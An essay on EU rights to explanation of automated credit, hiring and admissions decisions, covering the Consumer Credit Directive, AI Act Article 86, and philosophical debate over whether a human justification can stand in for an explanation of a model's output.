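Two recent EU laws apply where people and models decide together, so a company can't necessarily avoid them by adding a genuine reviewer.

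The revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, consumers can ask for human intervention if a lender assesses their creditworthiness partly or wholly by automated processing of personal data. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses credit must promptly tell the applicant about the refusal, the automated processing and the right to a human assessment.

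The directive makes a member of the lender's staff responsible for explaining the decision, but the model produced much of what they have to explain. To explain it properly, they need an accurate account of the model's output from someone who can test the model, and they need to know how the lender used that output.

The directive's wording separates the explanation from the review, so if the officer refuses again, the reasons for the second refusal shouldn't replace the explanation of the first. But the right is only a few weeks old, countries have put it into their own laws, and courts have yet to decide how much detail about a model is enough.

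Article 86 of the AI Act covers a wider range of decisions, including some about work, education and public benefits as well as credit. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone who considers that effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

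When Metikoš wrote about Uber in 2023, the proposed AI Act contained no such right, and Metikoš considered this a serious gap, which the final version partly fills. A driver whose account Uber closed after an interview could probably ask what part the software played, because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that companies use to decide whether to end someone's work.

Article 86 requires less explanation of the model than *CK* does. An organisation might explain the system's role by writing "the software flagged your account, and a member of staff then examined ten of your trips". This explains when the model was used but not why it flagged the account. A court might hold that an explanation isn't meaningful without the reason for the flag, but the article doesn't expressly require the organisation to explain the logic of the processing. The organisation may also have bought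 the system from another company and have little information about how it works.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (United States) | Refusals of credit and other adverse action by lenders | The principal factors scored, the factors a person reviewed, or both, depending on where the applicant failed |
| GDPR, after *CK* | Decisions based solely on automated processing, including some scores that others rely on heavily | How the system actually used the person's data |
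| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | The lender's assessment, the logic of the automated part and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the organisation's decision |

The last two rights overlap when a bank uses AI to assess a consumer. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a refused borrower will usually do better to rely on the credit directive, which explicitly covers the logic of the assessment. Article 86 may matter more to people affected by decisions that no such specialised law covers.

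It is not entirely clear when people can start to use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 for uses such as credit and employment. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, which suggests that the right already exists. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in that chapter, so an organisation that received a request today could argue that it has no high-risk system yet. Someone who wants an explanation before December 2027 would be safer asking under the GDPR or the credit directive, if either applies.

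## Whether a justification is enough for the person affected

Most of the laws described above entitle people to learn something about how an organisation reached its decision. Some philosophers think an applicant instead needs to know whether the refusal was right, and that a good justification can show this even if nobody knows how the model produced its output. On this view, a loan officer who said "your income was too low" without knowing what had lowered the score might have told the applicant everything that mattered.

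### The argument for justification

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) defend this view in *Justifiability and AI*. Babic and Cohen still object to LIME and SHAP, and now argue that such software is presented as giving motivating reasons but gives normative ones at most. If so, it makes sense to stop calling these reasons an explanation and ask whether they are good reasons.

Part of Babic and colleagues' argument is that people can trust a model they can't understand, as long as it is reliable and justifiable. People trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and the institutions that approve medicines, although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Understanding also doesn't guarantee trust. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, fully transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs, which weighs all the proper factors but also cuts a patient's chances by a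 tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less. On this view, the patients need a moral defence of how the algorithm distributes benefits and harms.

The sports car is an awkward example for them, because we object to the algorithm only after seeing how it works. If the hospital had kept the algorithm secret and justified each refusal by the patient's medical condition, drivers of red sports cars would not have known that anything was wrong.

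The comparison with paracetamol is also limited, because a trial shows that a drug works for most people, whereas a refused applicant is asking about one case. A bank might have excellent evidence that its model predicts default and still have refused this applicant because of someone else's missed payment.

Defenders of justification also argue that models often rely on stand-ins for what matters. Suppose a model lowers someone's score because they have moved house three times in two years. Knowing this does very little to help the applicant judge whether the bank was right to refuse the loan. A justification would deal with income, debts and the size of the repayments, and the applicant could dispute it by showing that the loan was affordable. It might also be better advice, because most people would find it easier to keep their repayments below a third of their income than to satisfy every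 quirk of a model.

Whether this is good advice depends on who has the power to decide. If a loan officer can approve the loan on evidence of affordability, the applicant should collect their payslips and ignore the score. If the bank refuses everyone below the cut-off, payslips won't help, and the applicant needs to know what lowered the score. The argument for justification therefore assumes that the reviewer really reconsiders the case. The Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had failed to prove that its reviewers did so.

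### A good reason that hides an unlawful one

Tajouri and colleagues describe a company whose software rejects job applicants who live outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says it prefers local people to support the local economy and strengthen the community. Many applicants would find that reasonable, but the company may be using addresses to exclude people from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. Tajouri and colleagues acknowledge that people may choose a justification because it will be acceptable and withhold the true reason.

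The person who gives the reason may be honest. Suppose a bank's model in effect recommends refusing white applicants whose debt repayments would exceed 40% of their income, but sets the limit at 30% for Black applicants. A Black applicant's repayments would be 35%, so the model recommends refusal. The loan officer checks the figures, agrees that 35% is a lot, and tells the applicant so. The officer believes this explanation, the figure is correct, and a cautious bank could reasonably set its limit at 30%. But a white applicant with the same finances would have got the loan.

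An officer who sees one file at a time can't tell whether the bank applies its reasons consistently. Defenders of justification reply that an auditor can, by comparing the reasons the bank has given in many cases. If the bank told one applicant that 35% was too much but lent to others at 38%, the auditor can find the inconsistency without looking inside the model.

This is a good reply if the bank always gives the same kind of reason. But an officer might cite repayments in one case, a new job in the next and a short credit history in a third. Each reason could be sensible, and the auditor would have no single limit to check. Zhou and Joachims' program could find a checkable justification for either risk label in more than two-thirds of cases, which shows how much freedom a flexible choice of reasons allows.

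An auditor with access to the model could also test it directly, but the applicant can do neither check because they have only one letter, which gives one good reason.

### What a responsible reviewer needs

The officer in this example took part in discrimination without knowing it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ask who is to blame in such a case. They imagine a human resources manager, Herbert, who rejects a Black applicant, April, because a hiring system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds for thinking it fair because an independent body has accredited it.

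Baum and colleagues' main premise is that people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Herbert knows he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't morally responsible for the discrimination. If nobody else could have foreseen it either, April has suffered a wrong for which she can't properly hold anyone responsible.

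If Herbert knew what the system had relied on, he might see that it gave great weight to April's university, hobbies and postcode, even if it never used race directly. He might then realise that the university was historically Black and the postcode covered a mostly Black neighbourhood, and check how the system had rated similar candidates.

Baum and colleagues also consider a case where Herbert and the system disagree. Herbert puts April among his top three candidates because of her experience, her grades and the language she speaks, but the system leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert's reasons for choosing April are good but not conclusive, so he could be persuaded either way. Without the system's reasons, he can only guess which of them is right. When they agree, the recommendation doesn't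 change his decision, so the system could improve his decision only when they disagree, which is also when it is hardest to use.

One objection is that Herbert could follow whichever of them has been right more often. Baum and colleagues accept that this would sometimes work. But their track records may be equally good, and in hiring a track record is hard to establish because nobody finds out how the rejected candidates would have done.

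They also specify what the system's reasons should contain, which is more than a list of important factors. In another version of the story, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The system gives her no credit for Yale and also counts the bribe as evidence against her character. Herbert might agree with denying her the credit but not with counting the bribe against her character. From a counterfactual explanation, he would learn that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. This is true, but he still wouldn't know which of the two effects the bribe had, so he couldn't work out how far his judgment differs from the system's.

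Those who favour justification can answer that Herbert mainly needs to know what he has overlooked. If someone shows him good evidence that candidates like April tend to leave within a year, he can take it into account, whether or not the system did. This seems right for the decision about April. But software that wrote justifications for the system's recommendations could produce the same one for a biased recommendation. Herbert might then have a better reason to reject April and still not know about the bias, which would continue to affect every other Black woman who applied.

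An expert will sometimes spot a false fact or a faulty inference in the justification for a bad decision. The usual response assumes that there is always such a flaw to find, but an expert would have found none in the bank case, where the officer's figure was correct and the limit was reasonable.

Baum and colleagues admit that some systems may work in ways that people can't grasp as reasons. They propose to approximate such a system with a simpler one, much as LIME does, and take the reasons from that. Herbert would then have to ask whether the approximation was faithful.

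### Keeping the model out of the final decision

A different solution is to arrange the work so that a person can explain the decision without mentioning the model. Buijsman (2026) proposes this in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, after arguing against philosophers who think an accurate model needs no explanation.

The case for relying on accuracy resembles a common defence of criminal trials. Trials sometimes convict the innocent, but we accept them as just if they reach the right verdict often enough. By the same reasoning, a hospital that chose a less accurate model because it was easier to explain would be harming the patients whose illnesses the model missed.

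Buijsman replies that an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because people decide what to do with its output. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those who worked alone were right 55.5% of the time. Others saw the output of a system that was 86% accurate and could then revise their answers. They were right 53.9% of the time, and when they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases.

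People can also trust a model too much. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters given a system with 85% accuracy did worse than those given one with 75% accuracy, apparently because they made less effort.

These results show that accuracy isn't enough, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that showing people feature attributions or counterfactuals has usually made little or no difference to their decisions. He points out that people in these studies didn't get better at predicting the model either, and suggests that the methods failed to give them any real understanding. A study by Spatola is somewhat more encouraging. People solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got bare answers relied on it more, and kept relying on it just as much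 after its answers got worse. Still, much of Buijsman's case depends on better explanations than most organisations now have.

He therefore looks for uses of AI that don't require them, and gives three examples.

- A system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests but doesn't say whether the patient has sepsis. Doctors make the diagnosis and can explain it by the test results.
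- In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either found something suspicious, the woman had further tests.
- A health insurer's system pays the claims that it scores highly. It sends the rest to employees, who decide them without any help from AI.

In each case, the person who delivers the bad news can give their own reasons for it. An employee who rejects an insurance claim, for example, has read the claim and can discuss it with the customer. The system only issues approvals, which nobody is likely to contest.

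This is a better answer than asking reviewers to justify a model's outputs, because the stated reasons really are the reviewer's own. But the model can still affect whose claims are rejected. Suppose that 10% of the claims from each of two neighbourhoods are invalid. The insurer's system automatically pays 90% of claims from the first neighbourhood and 50% from the second, and is no better than chance at telling which are valid. Employees review the rest and reject the invalid ones. They will reject 1% of all claims from the first neighbourhood and 5% from the second. Every rejection will be correct and the employees will be able to explain it, but claims from the second neighbourhood will be five times as likely to be rejected.

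A customer could reasonably ask why the insurer rejected the claim and why anyone examined it at all. The employee can answer only the first question. Similarly, if only the AI system found something suspicious on a breast scan, a doctor can explain the later diagnosis but may be unable to say why the woman had to come back.

Buijsman concedes that if an opaque model leads to better results despite these difficulties, concern for results gives no reason to reject it. He would then have to rely on procedural reasons, such as people's interest in being able to plan their lives and speak up for themselves. Publishing a system's aims and error rates would help people object to the system as a whole, but it wouldn't help someone who accepts the system and thinks it got their own case wrong.

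### Justifications in law

Górski also wants a person to take responsibility for the decision, but asks for more than that person's own reasons. He thinks a lender should set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument from these to the refusal. He argues that explanation software grew out of developers' needs, while consumers need information they can act on, which raw weights and formulas don't provide. When he and colleagues showed such explanations to lawyers, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret them.

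He compares the bank to a court that consults an expert. A Polish court isn't bound by an expert's opinion, and even when it agrees, it can't simply write in its judgment that the expert has decided the case. A bank that buys a score from a credit agency should likewise give its own grounds. EU credit law partly settles what those grounds should cover, since lenders must assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other finances. An officer who began with "Your income was too low" would have to add the income figure, the repayments and the rule that makes that income insufficient for those repayments.

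An expert gives reasoning that a judge can question, but a score comes without any. The bank can justify agreeing with the score, but it can't check how the agency reached it. Górski's own example of age discrimination shows that technical explanations can help here. He would interpret the right to explanation to include both the technical explanation and the legal justification, which is a stronger position than asking for justification alone.

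US courts have sometimes allowed a company to keep its tool's workings secret where there was a separate rationale for the decision. Górski cites the *Loomis* case in Wisconsin, which concerned COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Secrecy is reasonable if the judge would have passed the same sentence without the score, but otherwise the separate rationale leaves out something that affected the sentence.

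Górski thinks language models could eventually draft justifications from the facts of a case and the output of explanation software. Because the models can produce convincing falsehoods, he would add a layer of logical rules that express expert knowledge. Such rules could confirm that the bank requires a minimum income and that the applicant fell short of it, but not that the bank refused for this reason, unless someone had recorded how it decided.

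*The Case Against Explainability* is more pessimistic about what software can contribute. It identifies four functions that giving reasons serves in law:

- It leads to better and fairer decisions, because people who must defend a decision take more care over it.
- It supports due process, because people can challenge reasons they know.
- It respects the people involved as capable of giving and understanding reasons.
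- It strengthens the authority of whoever decides, because people accept decisions more readily when they come with reasons.

Computed explanations can't serve the first function, the paper argues, because a model's decisions are no more careful when they will have to be explained. They serve the second poorly, since they offer clues for specialists, which a layperson can't use in an appeal. The paper also expresses doubt that a machine can show respect for a person. Computed explanations serve only the fourth function well, which is dangerous because a fluent explanation can lead people to accept a wrong decision.

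The strongest reply is that people still choose and test the model. A bank that knows it must explain its refusals may choose a simpler model or test its existing one more thoroughly. The paper accepts that there may be some effect on designers but expects it to be small. Its due process criticism applies better to a page of charts than to a plain sentence. If software finds that a missed payment lowered the score and the bank tells the applicant, someone who has never missed a payment can have the record corrected.

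The first function is also a good reason to want a human reviewer, provided the reviewer has to give reasons before deciding. A loan officer who must write down why a loan is unaffordable may find that the applicant can afford it. But if the bank won't change the refusal, requiring the officer to give reasons only makes the refusal letter more persuasive.

### What applicants to French universities wanted

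Tajouri and colleagues distinguish four ways to make a decision acceptable to the person receiving it: appealing to sound technical methods, to laws or other norms, to values the person shares, or to whatever arguments emerge from a genuine discussion. They apply this scheme to Parcoursup, the national platform French school-leavers use to apply to university. The platform matches students to courses, while universities set their own selection criteria, which some apply by hand and others with local algorithms.

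Parcoursup replaced a system that had often used lotteries to choose between equally good candidates, without any legal basis. The government could therefore say that the new system was technically better and complied with the law. Neither point satisfied rejected students, who had wanted advice about which courses to apply for and got information about how the algorithm worked. They didn't dispute that the system was legal, but they believed that a good student deserved a place on the course of their choice and that the system had broken that promise.

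Many also disliked the absence of people and wanted to talk to someone who ran the course, to find out why they were rejected and to argue their case. Tajouri and colleagues conclude that discussion is the most promising approach, but it would take a lot of staff time. A single department can receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons a year, and 1,000 conversations of 15 minutes each would take 250 hours. Universities usually send standard replies instead.

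In a 2023 poll, 83% of respondents said they found Parcoursup stressful, and in a 2019 survey 27% of students called it unfair. These figures don't show what better reasons would achieve, because neither survey compared students who had received different kinds of reason. Competing for a popular course would be stressful even if every rejection were explained well.

Admissions to master's courses, which use a separate platform, show that a true reason can still be inadequate for the person affected. Tajouri and colleagues draw on a book by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie, who report that the rules forbid selecting these students by their grades. The director of one law programme admitted that it did so anyway. The platform recorded rejected applicants as having a "satisfactory level" and successful ones as having an "excellent level". One rejected applicant, who wanted to become a notary, had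 a good academic record and had done internships in the profession. She felt that the university had ignored her plans and motivation.

A sympathetic conversation about her plans might have left her feeling that the university had treated her fairly. But if nobody told her that the programme selected by grades, she would have had a false idea of why it had rejected her and lacked the fact most useful in an appeal.

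### Why feeling fairly treated is not evidence about the model

People's sense of fairness depends on more than whether the reasons they receive are true. Tajouri and colleagues cite research in which people considered assessments by an algorithm less fair and less trustworthy than identical assessments by a human. The content was the same, so it can't explain the difference in ratings. An organisation could therefore make its decisions seem fairer by having an employee sign them, even if the employee hadn't reviewed them.

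An empty reason can also be persuasive. *The Case Against Explainability* cites an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which people were more willing to go along with a computer's request if it came with a "placebic" justification, which looks like a reason but contains no information. The paper also notes that researchers who develop explanations for the public increasingly study how to raise trust and satisfaction. An explanation designed to raise trust and satisfaction could do so without being true.

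The difficulty would remain even if people were much harder to persuade. Suppose two banks send refused applicants the same letter, which says that their income was too low. The first bank's model uses income, and low income reduced these applicants' scores. The second bank's model doesn't receive income and reduced its applicants' scores because of their postcodes. The applicants know only what is in the letter, so if the two groups are otherwise alike, they should on average find it equally clear, reasonable and fair. No survey of their opinions of the letter could therefore reveal which bank's explanation is faithful to its model and which is false.

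Low ratings of an explanation are also poor evidence that it is false. Someone who learns that their score fell because they closed an unused credit card may find the explanation absurd and unfair, even though it is true. Their complaint may be a good reason to change the model.

Applicants are the best judges of whether they understood the letter, whether anyone listened to them, and whether they had a chance to correct a mistake. Buijsman cites legal philosophers who hold that defendants should be able to present their evidence even when it isn't needed to reach the right result, and that perceptions of fairness deserve attention in their own right. A bank that takes this seriously has good reason to ask refused applicants how it treated them, but it has to test the model to find out whether income lowered their scores.
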